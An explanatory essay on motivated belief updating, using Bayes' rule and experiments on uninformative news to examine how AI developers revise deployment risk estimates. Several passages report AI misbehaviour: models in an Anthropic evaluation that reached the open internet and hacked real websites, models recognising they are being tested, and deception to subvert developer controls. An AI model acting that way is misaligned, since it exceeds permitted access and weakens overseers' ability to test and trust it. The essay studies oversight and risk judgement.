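# Motivated belief updating in AI developers' estimates of deployment risk

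## What good and bad news should do to a risk estimate

Motivated belief updating is revising a judgement partly in response to evidence and partly towards what one would like to be true. Economists and psychologists have studied it mostly in the laboratory, with volunteers who judge their own abilities or bet on an asset. It may also matter at companies that build advanced AI systems, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where the people who build a system also judge how dangerous it would be to release. They continue to judge the danger after release, as sales figures, reviews and incident reports reach them. Nobody appears to have run a controlled experiment on these people, so any conclusion about them has to rest on experiments with others, the record of insiders in other hazardous industries, and what the developers have published about themselves.

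Before a launch, a team writes down a risk estimate, which is its judgement of how likely the deployment is to cause a defined harm, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. After the launch, the team hears news, such as record sales, delighted customers, eight weeks without an incident, a hostile newspaper article or a rival's accident. Some of this news bears on the danger and some does not, but nearly all of it is pleasant or unpleasant to hear. The estimate has drifted if it moves further than the evidence warrants. Drift is optimistic if the estimated risk falls too far and pessimistic if it rises too far. To identify drift, an observer needs to know what the estimate would have been if only the evidence had moved it.

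### Bayes' rule in odds form

The standard answer is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 5% chance that a system has a dangerous flaw is the same as odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. In the form that the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* gives, updating then takes one multiplication:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

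The prior odds are the odds of danger before the news, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the news if the deployment is dangerous, divided by its probability if the deployment is safe. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds, so a ratio of 3 triples the odds of danger and a ratio of one third cuts them to a third. Nothing else about the news affects the calculation, including how vivid it is or how much money depends on it.

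Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds (about −2.94 for odds of 1 to 19), and each piece of news adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, recommends this scale mainly because it makes the strength of evidence easier to grasp. A fall from 50% to 40% looks much bigger than a fall from 5% to 3.4%, but a likelihood ratio of two thirds produces both. Estimates of catastrophic risk tend to sit near zero, where even strong evidence may move them by only a few percentage points. Adding is correct only if each item is new information given the earlier ones. A test result, a blog post about the result and a news story about the blog post are one piece of evidence, and a team that counts all three will move its estimate too far even without wishful thinking.

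News that is equally probable whether or not a hypothesis is true has a likelihood ratio of one, so it should leave the estimate unchanged. Such news is called non-diagnostic, or uninformative. *Expectation Formation under Uninformative Signals* (Kieren and Weber, 2020) describes an experiment that used such news. Volunteers judged whether an asset was drawing its payoffs from a good or a bad distribution. The good one paid the high amount 50% of the time and the low amount 20% of the time, the bad one reversed those two figures, and both paid the middle amount 30% of the time. A high payoff therefore multiplied the odds on the good distribution by 2.5, and a middle payoff multiplied them by one.

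The middle payoff was a gain of 1 for some volunteers and a loss of 1 for others. These payoffs differ in valence, which is whether news is welcome or unwelcome to the person who receives it, apart from what it is evidence for. Bayes' rule has no term for valence, but the volunteers' estimates still varied with it.

### Eight quiet weeks

A period without incidents is harder to weigh as evidence than a payoff in an experiment. Suppose a team estimates before launch that its system has a 5% chance of having a dangerous flaw, and that, for simplicity, only this flaw can cause the kind of incident in question. Eight weeks pass without such an incident.

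How much eight weeks without a visible incident should lower a risk estimate depends on how likely the flaw was to cause one in that time. If the flaw had only a 2% chance of causing one, the probability of eight weeks without an incident was 98% with the flaw and 100% without it. The likelihood ratio is 0.98, so the odds of a flaw go from 1:19 to 0.98:19 and the estimate falls from 5% to about 4.9%. The eight weeks are almost no evidence in this case. If the flaw had a 60% chance of causing an incident, the probability of seeing none was only 40% with the flaw. The eight weeks are then fairly strong evidence, because the likelihood ratio is 0.4, which changes the odds to 0.4:19 and lowers the estimate to about 2.1%.

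| Chance that the flaw causes a visible incident in eight weeks | Likelihood ratio of silence | Estimate after silence (from 5%) | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 4.9% | −0.02 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 4.0% | −0.22 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 2.1% | −0.92 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.3% | −3.00 |

If a flaw has a 2% chance of showing in each period, it would take about 45 quiet periods, or seven years, to provide as much evidence against it as one quiet period in which it had a 60% chance of showing. Even that assumes that each period gives the flaw a new chance to show. A flaw that needs a trigger nobody has yet supplied, or that is in a part of the system nobody logs, does not become more likely to surface as the weeks go by.

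The 2% and the 60% could describe the same flaw. The chance of a visible incident is the chance that the flaw causes an incident multiplied by the chance that somebody notices it. If a flaw causes an incident in 60% of eight-week periods, the chance of a visible incident in such a period is 60% if monitoring catches everything and 2% if it catches one incident in thirty.

Anthropic had a quiet period in 2026 that reflected gaps in its monitoring rather than an absence of incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out that models in one of the company's evaluations had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. The company did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reports that it has since extended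 its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer on their own). A month without reported incidents ought therefore to be stronger evidence of low risk after that change than before it.

Whether a month was "quiet" also depends on what counts as an incident. Anthropic's definition of a "critical safety incident" covers theft or malicious alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also covers a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. A month with no such incidents can still include near misses, which are also evidence.

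Correct updating produces small falls after quiet periods. In the 2% case, the team should give a 99.9% chance to a quiet period, which would lower the estimate very slightly, and a 0.1% chance to an incident, which would raise it to 100%. Weighted by those probabilities, the two possible estimates average 5%, the same as the current one. So a series of slowly declining estimates is not in itself a sign of drift. The size of the decline is more revealing, because a reviewer can use it to calculate how likely the team assumed the flaw was to show itself. A team that goes from 5% to 2% after eight quiet weeks, with no other evidence, has implicitly assumed that the flaw, if present, had about a 60% chance of showing itself in that time, and the reviewer can ask where that figure came from.

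The rule is arithmetic and applies to AI developers as it does to anyone else. But the numbers in the example are invented, and a real developer often has no good way to judge how visible a flaw would be when it has never seen the flaw. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites the company's experience with earlier models as evidence that severe and pervasive misalignment, broadly a model's hidden disposition to act in ways its makers would reject, is unlikely in the current ones. This is the quiet-weeks argument on a larger scale, and its strength depends on how likely it is that a misaligned earlier model would have been noticed. The same report lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, may be more common than Anthropic believes. If so, good test results are weaker evidence than they look.

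### Evidence for one question and not for another

The likelihood ratio of a piece of news depends on the question being asked. According to thezvi, Anthropic factors each misalignment risk into the probability that the problem occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The same news can be informative about one of these factors but not another.

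Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 after what the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) describes as the biggest public stock offering ever. This was very welcome news for employees who hold shares, but it should not have changed their estimate of whether the deployed models contain a dangerous flaw. Investors cannot see hidden flaws in a model any better than its makers can, so the offering was about as likely with such a flaw as without one. The offering may still matter for estimates of the risk from future models. The newspaper also reports that the company now faces pressure from shareholders for profits, which could affect how carefully it handles its next models.

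Record sales work in a similar way, except that this good news should raise the risk estimate. Suppose the chance of a flaw is still 5%, and a flawed system has a 1% chance of causing serious harm in every million user-weeks (one user for one week). Over 10 million user-weeks, a flawed system has about a 10% chance of causing harm, so the overall risk is about 0.5%. Over 100 million user-weeks, those probabilities rise to 63% and 3.2%. If sales are ten times higher than the team planned for, the probability of a flaw should stay at 5%, but the estimated risk of the deployment should rise more than sixfold. Anthropic made this kind of allowance in its June 2026 system card, the document on testing that it publishes with a model. It kept its rating of alignment risk at "low" for the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but noted that general availability of Fable 5 opened new pathways to harm.

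Heavy use also affects how much a later absence of reported harm should lower the estimate. If every serious harm would come to light, 100 million user-weeks without one lower the probability of a flaw to 1.9%, compared with 4.5% after 10 million. The sales figures themselves add little evidence about flaws, even though more capable models sell better and some dangers grow with capability, because the team already measured the model's capabilities before launch.

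How much a hostile article should change a reader's risk estimate depends on what the reader already knew. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew on Anthropic's own August report. The article was alarming and informative to most readers. It was unwelcome to the people who wrote the report, but they had already weighed everything it contained about the filters. They could err by becoming more worried because the headline was unpleasant, or just as easily by dismissing the underlying lapse as bad press.

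A competitor's accident can be good news commercially and still be a reason for a developer to raise its own risk estimate. If the competitor trains and tests its models in much the same way, the accident is evidence that the developer's system may share the flaw. Suppose the developer initially puts the probability of this at 5%, and the accident is twice as probable if its system shares the flaw as it is otherwise. The odds then rise from 1:19 to 2:19, and the probability rises to about 9.5%.

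### How developers state risk

Few developers publish an estimate as precise as 5%. They more commonly publish a verbal rating or a finding about a threshold. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Such ratings are coarse, so a fall from 4.9% to 2.1% might not change the wording, while a much smaller movement might change it if the estimate lies near a boundary. In another of its risk tables, Anthropic used a comparison, "very low, but higher than" before, which can show a change within a category.

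A threshold finding is coarser still, since it has only two values. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, and added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber capability, the subject of eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), is another such threshold. Most of these thresholds concern what a model can do. The likelihood of harm also depends on safeguards and on who uses the model.

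Developers publish these judgements in longer documents called risk reports, in which they argue how large the risks from their models are. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks. Each report has to cover how a model might cause a catastrophe, the evidence on its capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards, and the remaining risk. The company's own experts write the draft, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it.

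A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry was the first to formally adopt safety cases, in 1965, and engineers maintain them from the start of development until the system is retired. A safety case should therefore be updated as news arrives. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that the conclusion must concern outcomes, so showing that the developer tested the system with the best techniques is not enough. Bowman and colleagues called their document a risk report because they were describing the existing level of risk, not claiming to have reached a level fixed in advance. The choice of form may affect drift, because someone writing a safety case knows from the start which conclusion it has to reach, while a risk report can in principle reach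 any conclusion.

### Belief, statement and tolerance

A rating change or a decision to launch may reflect a change in how dangerous the developer thinks the system is, in what it says publicly, or in how much risk it will accept. An outsider who sees the new rating or the launch may conclude that the developer's view of the danger has changed.

A company's statements about risk can change while most of the reasoning behind them stays the same. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing cybersecurity incidents. On thezvi's reading, the claims in Anthropic's report still supported "very low", and the company chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had grown. Greater uncertainty is itself a change of belief,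 so even this example does not fully separate a changed statement from a changed belief. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it would plan as though new models could pose a "high" risk, as Coulton (2025) summarised in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*. This is a clearer case, because a company can sensibly prepare for something it thinks improbable.

Developers' statements about risk also vary with audience and subject. About ten weeks after the "low" rating, Anthropic warned in its prospectus for investors that its technology "could pose catastrophic or existential risk to humanity", according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic says its AI technology ‘could pose catastrophic or existential risk’* (2026). Its beliefs need not have changed in between, because the rating concerned one kind of harm from current models, whereas a prospectus warns investors of what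 could go wrong without giving a probability. Private beliefs may differ from both statements. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that those who develop the technology sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. This is one man's account of his colleagues' opinions, and it concerns future systems more than those already rated.

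Tolerance for risk is the easiest of the three to mistake for belief, because it shows only in what a company does. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes such policies as protocols for keeping risks at an acceptable level. Applying one requires an estimate of the risk and a threshold for acceptable risk, and a launch can go ahead because either has changed. Anthropic changed its threshold in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now says that it cannot commit unilaterally to the strictest measures, because a pause by one careful developer could let less careful ones set the pace. Whether or not it is sound, that argument is about what to do at a given level of risk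 and gives no reason to lower the risk estimate.

Wishful thinking could distort a developer's risk estimate or its threshold for acceptable risk, and the result would look the same from outside. Anthropic's current policy makes the two somewhat easier to tell apart, because each risk report has to assess the remaining risk first and then explain separately whether the benefits justify it.

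## Why an estimate might move on news that proves nothing

A team that changes its risk estimate after hearing news that gives no evidence about the risk is responding to something else. Some explanations, mostly from economics, attribute the change to what people would like to believe, while others attribute it only to an error of reasoning. The two kinds of explanation predict different responses to welcome and unwelcome news, so researchers can in principle use experiments to distinguish them.

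### Workers who decide that the job is safe

In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens published a model of workers in hazardous jobs. According to FEE's *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996), the workers accept the job because it pays more, then change their minds about the danger to reduce cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of doubting a choice they have already made. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) describes the workers as foreseeing, when they take the job, that they will later distort their beliefs about its hazards and may then not invest in safety technology.

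The workers accept worse precautions later in exchange for less fear now. Suppose a worker runs a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost him the equivalent of $100,000. After the first year, a $400 guard goes on sale that would remove the danger in the second. A worker who still accepts the 1% figure buys the guard and is $600 better off on average, while one who has persuaded himself that the job is safe doesn't buy it. Persuading himself is still the better choice if a year of fear would have been worse than losing $600. If no guard ever goes on sale, the false belief does him no harm, so denial should be most common where the estimate affects no decision.

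Factory workers mostly risk their own health, whereas people at an AI developer mostly put others at risk, so their discomfort would presumably come less from fear of injury than from doubt about whether they should be doing the work. The model also has no role for news; it explains why someone's risk estimate might fall after they join a company, whatever happens next. To explain why the estimate might move after a good sales report, one has to add that people need an excuse for believing what they want to believe, and that a pleasant but irrelevant event can serve as one.

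Workers' beliefs about danger bear some relation to the actual danger, which suggests there are limits to how much they can deny. Viscusi, in *Job Safety*, cites a study of 496 workers in which more people regarded their job as dangerous where injury rates were higher, and *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* also reports that perceived risk rises with an industry's actual risk. But workers could rank industries correctly and still underrate the danger in every one of them.

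Workers may underrate a danger for reasons other than a wish to believe they are safe. *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* (Seabury, Reville and colleagues, 2005) reviews studies of construction workers, who tended to underestimate the risks of their routine tasks and overestimate those of tasks they rarely performed. Railway shunters, who couple and uncouple train cars, showed a similar pattern. The paper's explanation is that people judge how likely an event is by how easily an example comes to mind, and a danger they meet every day stops seeming remarkable. AI developers could come to feel the same way about a system they have run for months, even if they had no wish to think it safe.

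### The price of a pleasant belief

Brunnermeier and Parker offer a more general theory. People enjoy good prospects and dread bad ones before anything has happened, so an optimistic belief is pleasant in itself, but it also leads to worse decisions. In the theory, people unconsciously hold the beliefs that give them the highest average well-being, taking both effects into account. They do not know that their beliefs may be biased, so a person with an optimistic estimate can be sincere.

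A little optimism typically does a person more good than harm, because the pleasure grows in proportion to the bias while the harm from bad decisions grows roughly with the square of the bias. Suppose the true risk is 5%, and each percentage point by which a person underestimates it gives her 10 units of comfort. Her worse decisions lose her 2 units times the square of the number of points. Underestimating by one point gains her 10 units and loses her 2. She does best at 2.5 points, where she gains 25 and loses 12.5, and at 5 points the gain and the loss are equal. The first point does little harm because someone with an accurate estimate is already making the best decision, and a small departure from it leaves her only slightly worse off.

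Bias should therefore shrink as mistakes become more harmful. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, a person can swap an uncertain income for a fixed one equal to its average. She stays optimistic and declines if the uncertainty is small, but takes a more realistic view and accepts if it is large.

People hold back from a comforting belief only to the extent that being wrong would hurt them personally. If an AI system would mainly harm strangers, an employee who owns shares in the company gets the comfort of a low risk estimate, while other people suffer most of the consequences if it is wrong. The theory would then predict more optimism about harm to outsiders than about, for example, whether the company's servers can handle next month's demand.

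In the standard version of the theory, people in effect choose their beliefs once and then update by Bayes' rule. A team might start at 2.5% when the evidence supports 5%, and then respond to eight quiet weeks as Bayes' rule requires. News the team recognised as non-diagnostic would not move its estimate. A reviewer who checked only whether each change was the right size would find nothing wrong, because all of the drift happened before the first estimate.

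Brunnermeier and Parker also consider people who choose their beliefs afresh in each period and then usually break Bayes' rule. A rise in the share price could change such people's estimates of risk without being evidence about that risk. It gives an employee more to look forward to, and so more to gain from believing that nothing will go wrong, but it also gives her more to lose from a bad decision.

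Asymmetric updating, in which people give good news more weight than equally strong bad news, cannot by itself explain why an estimate moves on non-diagnostic news. Giving an item extra weight amounts to raising its likelihood ratio to a higher power, and non-diagnostic news has a likelihood ratio of one, which stays one at any power. For the estimate to move, a wishful thinker must treat irrelevant news as evidence when it is welcome, while recognizing that it is irrelevant when it is unwelcome. Pure wishful thinking therefore predicts that the risk estimate will fall after welcome news and move little after unwelcome news.

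### When colleagues look away

Risk estimates at AI developers are usually the work of a group. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, asks when one member's denial makes denial more attractive to the others. In his model, the members of a team each decide whether to put effort into a joint project, and each receives

payoff = θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

Here θ is the value of the project, and 1 − α is the share of a member's outcome that depends on other people. Everyone sees the same news. Good news means θ has a positive value, θH, and bad news means it has a lower value, θL. A member can accept bad news and stop working, or deny it and carry on, which wastes effort but lets the member stay hopeful for a while.

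Denial is contagious if θL is below zero, meaning that continuing the project after bad news does damage. A member who accepts the bad news must also accept that her colleagues are making things worse, so the truth is more painful the more of them ignore it. If θL is above zero, the project is still worth something to her after bad news, and her colleagues' misplaced enthusiasm improves her prospects. This makes the truth easier to face, so denial by some members makes the others more realistic.

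A second condition determines whether the same team, with the same facts, could settle into either shared realism or shared denial:

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

In this formula q is the probability of good news. The left side reflects the appeal that believing in a good project would have anyway, and the right side is the damage that deluded colleagues do. Suppose q is 90%, θH is 1 and θL is −2. The left side is 0.3, so the condition holds if more than 15% of each member's outcome depends on the others. Then, if the members care moderately about hope, they can either all stay realistic or all deny bad news. If they care very little they stay realistic, and if they care a great deal they all deny it.

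Bénabou concludes that collective delusion is most likely when a venture uses new and complex technology, is usually profitable but has a small chance of disaster, and involves people who cannot easily leave. AI companies fit this description, except that their researchers can usually find other work. But he notes that people can also be trapped by a problem too large for any individual to affect, such as global warming. A global catastrophe caused by AI would also be a problem of this kind.

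Denial spreads in this way only if the damage reaches the members themselves. If it fell only on outsiders, θL could be positive for the staff even when it was strongly negative for everyone else. In hierarchies, Bénabou finds that subordinates tend to follow their leaders into realism or denial, because a leader's mistakes affect them more than theirs affect the leader. This matters at companies such as Anthropic, where the chief executive approves the risk report.

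The model includes only informative news, so applying it to news that proves nothing requires some extrapolation. A member who knows she always denies bad news learns nothing from remembering good news, so her belief stays where it was before any news arrived. A group like this would presumably dismiss a hostile article with nothing new in it as readily as it dismisses real warnings. Its estimate would not change after unwelcome news, as with an individual wishful thinker. But its members would also agree with each other, and an outsider could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

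### Reasons to lean towards danger

People can also have motives for overestimating a danger, such as avoiding disappointment. Drobner (2020), in *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, gives the example of students who expect poor grades so that the real ones will hurt less. This defence is most useful just before people learn the truth, whereas optimism is most enjoyable when they won't learn it for a long time. Drobner cites earlier research in which voters became less confident about their preferred candidate as election day approached. His own experiment supports only part of the idea, since people who expected to learn the truth soon updated neutrally, not pessimistically.

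An AI developer faces some uncertainties that will end soon and others that may never end. A team knows when a safety test's result will arrive and may brace for bad news in the days before, but there is no date on which it will learn that a deployed system has no hidden flaws. If timing matters as much as Drobner suggests, estimates should be most pessimistic shortly before a test result and most optimistic during a long deployment.

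Groups could sustain excessive gloom as well as excessive hope. Bénabou notes that his model would produce collective "defensive pessimism" if people cared more about avoiding disappointment than about enjoying hope, though he considers this case less realistic. In the abstract of a 2009 draft of the paper, he also mentions the opposite case of fatalism and collective resignation.

Fear of blame is another motive, although neither Bénabou nor Brunnermeier and Parker include it in their models. An evaluator who calls a system safe shortly before a disaster will have to answer for it, while a false warning may only annoy people. Suppose she thinks the right figure is equally likely to be anywhere between 1% and 10%, and each point of understatement would harm her four times as much as a point of overstatement. The figure that minimises the expected harm to her is 8.2%, well above the 5.5% midpoint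 of her range. If a hostile article then makes her expect closer scrutiny and the ratio rises to nine, her best answer becomes 9.1%, even though her belief about the risk hasn't changed. A manager who would be blamed for a delayed launch has the opposite incentive, to state a low figure.

A person's professional identity may also rest on the danger being real. A researcher who has spent ten years warning about AI might find a quiet year unwelcome and a rival's accident vindicating. News that pleases the sales team would then be unwelcome to her, and the same news could push their risk estimates further apart. No experiment appears to have tested this on safety researchers, but a result from Drobner's experiment suggests how it could work. People who received good news about their rank on an IQ-related quiz rated such tests as more important for success in studies and work than people who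 received bad news did, though only when their true rank would stay hidden. Similarly, a pessimistic researcher might decide that a worrying safety test was well designed and a reassuring one was not, while an optimistic colleague might decide the opposite. Both could then apply Bayes' rule correctly, but to likelihood ratios they had chosen because they were convenient.

### Errors without a motive

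Some mistakes would move an estimate even if the person had no preference about the answer. Kieren and Weber use a version of Bayes' rule, adapted from earlier research, that allows for two of them:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

When c and d both equal one, this is Bayes' rule. If c is below one, the person underreacts to evidence, and if d is below one, she gives too little weight to her prior. When the news is non-diagnostic, only the second term remains. If her estimate is 5% and d is 0.9, her odds rise from about 0.053 to 0.071, and her estimate rises to 6.6%. The increase would be the same whether the news was praise or an insult.

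People may also average new items with old ones when they should be adding up the evidence. Kieren and Weber describe a 1977 study by Troutman and Shanteau, in which people judged which of two bags a sample of poker chips came from. Uninformative samples made their judgements less extreme, because they averaged these samples with the informative ones. Suppose a developer's estimate of 5% rests on four test results that each suggest 5%, and the developer treats an irrelevant fifth item as suggesting 50%. The average rises to 14%. If the estimate rested on 49 such results, the irrelevant item would raise it only to 5.9%. Averaging should therefore distort an estimate less when it rests on a lot of evidence, whereas the effect of neglecting the prior depends only on the estimate, however much evidence produced it.

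Both errors pull estimates towards 50%. Estimates of catastrophic risk are usually far below that, so even pleasant non-diagnostic news should raise them. Adding irrelevant good news to a safety briefing could therefore make its readers more worried.

Another error is to mistake a pleasant outcome for a favourable sign. The two often go together, since satisfied customers usually do mean that a product works, and angry ones have often found a fault. But an outcome can also be pleasant for reasons unrelated to the question. This was true of the middle payoff in Kieren and Weber's experiment, yet people became more optimistic about the asset when that payoff was a gain and more pessimistic when it was a loss. Kieren and Weber also suggest that people judge an outcome against what they expected, so a team that had hoped for record sales might take merely good sales as a bad sign. People can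 make this mistake without wanting a particular answer, and it should move their estimates in both directions.

### Predictions for non-diagnostic news

The table shows how each theory predicts a risk estimate below 50% will move. "Welcome" news is news that would please someone who wants the product to succeed, such as a rise in the share price. "Unwelcome" news would displease them, such as a hostile article that contains nothing new.

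| Theory | After welcome news | After unwelcome news |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal expectations, beliefs chosen once | No change (already too low) | No change (already too low) |
| Pure wishful thinking, alone or in a group | Falls | Little change |
| Defence against disappointment | Little change | Rises, mostly just before the truth comes out |
| Fear of blame for a disaster | Little change | Stated estimate rises |
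| Identity that rests on the danger | Little change | Rises |
| Neglect of the prior, or averaging | Rises | Rises |
| Valence mistaken for evidence | Falls | Rises |

A team's average may suggest the wrong explanation. If half the members are wishful thinkers and the other half are guarding against disappointment, the average will fall after welcome news and rise after unwelcome news, just as it would if everyone had mistaken valence for evidence. Telling these cases apart requires each person's estimates after both kinds of news. Showing the same news to people with no stake in the product would also help, because they could still mistake a cheerful report for evidence but would have no reason to wish it were true.

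## Experiments with news that carries no information

Experimenters can set the probabilities in a laboratory so that a piece of news carries no information about a danger. Any change in people's estimates is then an error. This lack of information is hard to prove for news in a company.

Kieren and Weber did this with the asset described earlier, whose middle payoff came up 30% of the time whether the asset was good or bad. They recruited 641 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A computer picked a good or bad asset with equal probability and kept it for ten rounds. In each round, participants saw one payoff and then stated the probability that the asset was good. All earlier payoffs stayed on the screen, so participants didn't have to remember them.

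Half the participants had an asset that paid +5, +1 or −3. The other half had one that paid +3, −1 or −5.

Some participants in each half only made forecasts. They earned 10 cents for every estimate within 5% of the correct figure, and nothing from the asset. The rest earned the same reward for accuracy but also chose before each round between the asset and a bond that always paid the middle amount. They kept a twentieth of what their choices earned. Before paying them, Kieren and Weber added two to every payoff in the half with the lower amounts, so both halves had the same money at stake.

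*Management Science* published the study in 2025, but the figures here come from the October 2020 draft. Beliefs moved by an average of 7.45 percentage points after an informative payoff. They moved by an average of 2.21 points after the middle payoff, which carried no information and should not have changed them. They tended to rise if the middle payoff was a gain and fall if it was a loss.

People changed their estimates after 68% of the 1,929 middle payoffs. Kieren and Weber compare this with an error rate of about 20% after informative payoffs, but they applied a stricter standard to middle payoffs, counting any change as an error. After informative payoffs, they counted only changes in the wrong direction. Someone who changed her estimate at random after every payoff would be wrong every time after middle payoffs and about half the time after informative ones, so the direction of the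 changes is better evidence than their number.

To measure direction, Kieren and Weber fitted an equation to the log-odds that the asset was good:

new log-odds = weight × old log-odds + effect of the payoff

| | Bayes' rule | All participants | With a bet | Forecast only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on old log-odds | 1 | 0.697 | 0.758 | 0.624 |
| Informative payoff (high or low) | ±0.916 | ±0.472 | ±0.369 | ±0.569 |
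| Middle payoff, a gain | 0 | +0.256 | +0.329 | +0.152 |
| Middle payoff, a loss | 0 | −0.258 | −0.234 | −0.291 |

A meaningless gain had more than half the effect of a genuinely good sign, partly because people gave the genuine signs only about half the weight they deserved. The middle payoff carried no information, yet it shifted beliefs by 0.256. In the example of the eight quiet weeks, a shift of that size would be right after a quiet period in which a flaw had a 23% chance of showing up, which is a modest amount of evidence.

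The effect was smaller among more skilled and attentive participants, but it did not disappear. The better half of forecasters had coefficients of 0.161 after a gain and −0.182 after a loss, while the fifth of participants who answered fastest had coefficients of 0.702 and −0.594. The better forecasters' coefficients are smaller partly by construction, because Kieren and Weber ranked people by how close they came to the correct answers. Still, an AI developer's staff are probably more like the better forecasters than like people rushing through an online task, so the smaller figures are more relevant.

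Some participants may not have understood that the middle payoff carried no information. They knew its probability under both assets, but none of the comprehension questions in the draft's appendix covered what to conclude from it. The instructions there also twice list the middle payoff as −1 for people who would see +1, which could have confused them if the live version had the same error.

### Whether money made it worse

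Kieren and Weber conclude that having a stake in the asset strengthens the effect. The coefficient after a meaningless gain was 0.329 for people who could bet and 0.152 for people who only made forecasts, a difference of about twice its standard error. But the coefficient after a meaningless loss was slightly smaller for people who could bet.

The total effect of valence, which is the gap between the two coefficients, was 0.563 with a bet and 0.443 without one. Chance could easily have produced this difference of 0.12, since its standard error is about 0.14, judging by the t-statistics in the draft. People who could bet also changed their estimates after middle payoffs about 9 percentage points less often, perhaps because they paid closer attention to what the payoffs meant, as Kieren and Weber suggest.

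In the abstract of their 2020 draft, Kieren and Weber claimed that the bias becomes more severe when people are motivated to hold a particular belief. They left this claim out of the abstract published in *Management Science*. They may have shortened the abstract for other reasons, but the draft's numbers support the claim only weakly.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence that AI developers' employees who hold shares will react more to irrelevant news than those who don't, but it is better evidence that both groups will react.

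### What people believed beforehand

The reaction also depended on what people already believed about the asset. Among those who had bet on it, the coefficient for people who thought it was probably good was 0.213 after a meaningless gain and −0.366 after a meaningless loss. For people who thought it was probably bad, the coefficients were 0.740 and −0.102. In both groups, news that contradicted the existing belief had the larger effect.

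Kieren and Weber attribute the result to people comparing a payoff with what they expected. Someone who expects +5 finds +1 mildly disappointing, while someone who expects −3 finds it a relief. They note that ordinary confirmation bias would produce the opposite pattern, because it makes people give more weight to news that agrees with their beliefs.

A simpler explanation does not involve disappointment or relief. An uninformative payoff, whether positive or negative, may pull people back towards 50% by more than the equation allows for. Optimists would then fall a little further than expected, and pessimists would rise a little further. The averages of the two coefficients are consistent with this, at −0.08 for the optimists and +0.32 for the pessimists. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment was not designed to separate them.

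A team that puts the chance of a dangerous flaw at 5% is 95% confident that its system is safe, so it resembles the optimists. If the pattern carries over, a hostile article with nothing new in it should change such a team's estimate more than a flattering one would. A critic of the company would probably expect the opposite. The difference would shrink as the team became less confident, so the same people might react quite differently to the same article after a bad test result.

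### Neutral clues in a detective story

Experiments that use gains and losses cannot show how people respond to irrelevant news that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, because gains and losses are never neutral. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) tested this response in *Fooling Yourself*, with 379 participants at the University of Siena. Most of them read that one of two suspects had committed a series of thefts in a small town. In each of ten rounds, they received a clue and moved a slider to show which suspect they thought was guilty and how sure they were. They earned more the closer they came to the truth.

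Participants knew that each clue had a 45% chance of pointing to the real thief, a 30% chance of pointing to the other suspect, and a 25% chance of pointing to neither. The neutral clues mentioned neither suspect and had no emotional content. The story's opening scene also included irrelevant detail. An artist had sketched both men from witnesses' descriptions, but the portraits looked too alike to help.

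A second group read the same story, but instead of each neutral clue they saw a message saying there was no new clue that round. A third group had no story and judged which of two urns a series of coloured balls had come from. White balls, which were equally common in both urns, replaced the neutral clues.

| After an uninformative round | Neutral clue in the story | White ball | "No new clue" message |
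|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the correct belief, in percentage points | 14.2 | 10.3 | 5.1 |
| How often people changed their estimate | 76.3% | 63.6% | 61.7% |
| Share of people who went back towards 50% but otherwise updated sensibly | 45.3% | 30.9% | 10.7% |

The neutral clues made people less sure of whichever suspect they had been leaning towards, and many went back to exactly 50%. With the story, returning to 50% remained fairly common even when the previous belief had been strong. In effect, these participants discarded what they had learned because they had just read an uninformative clue.

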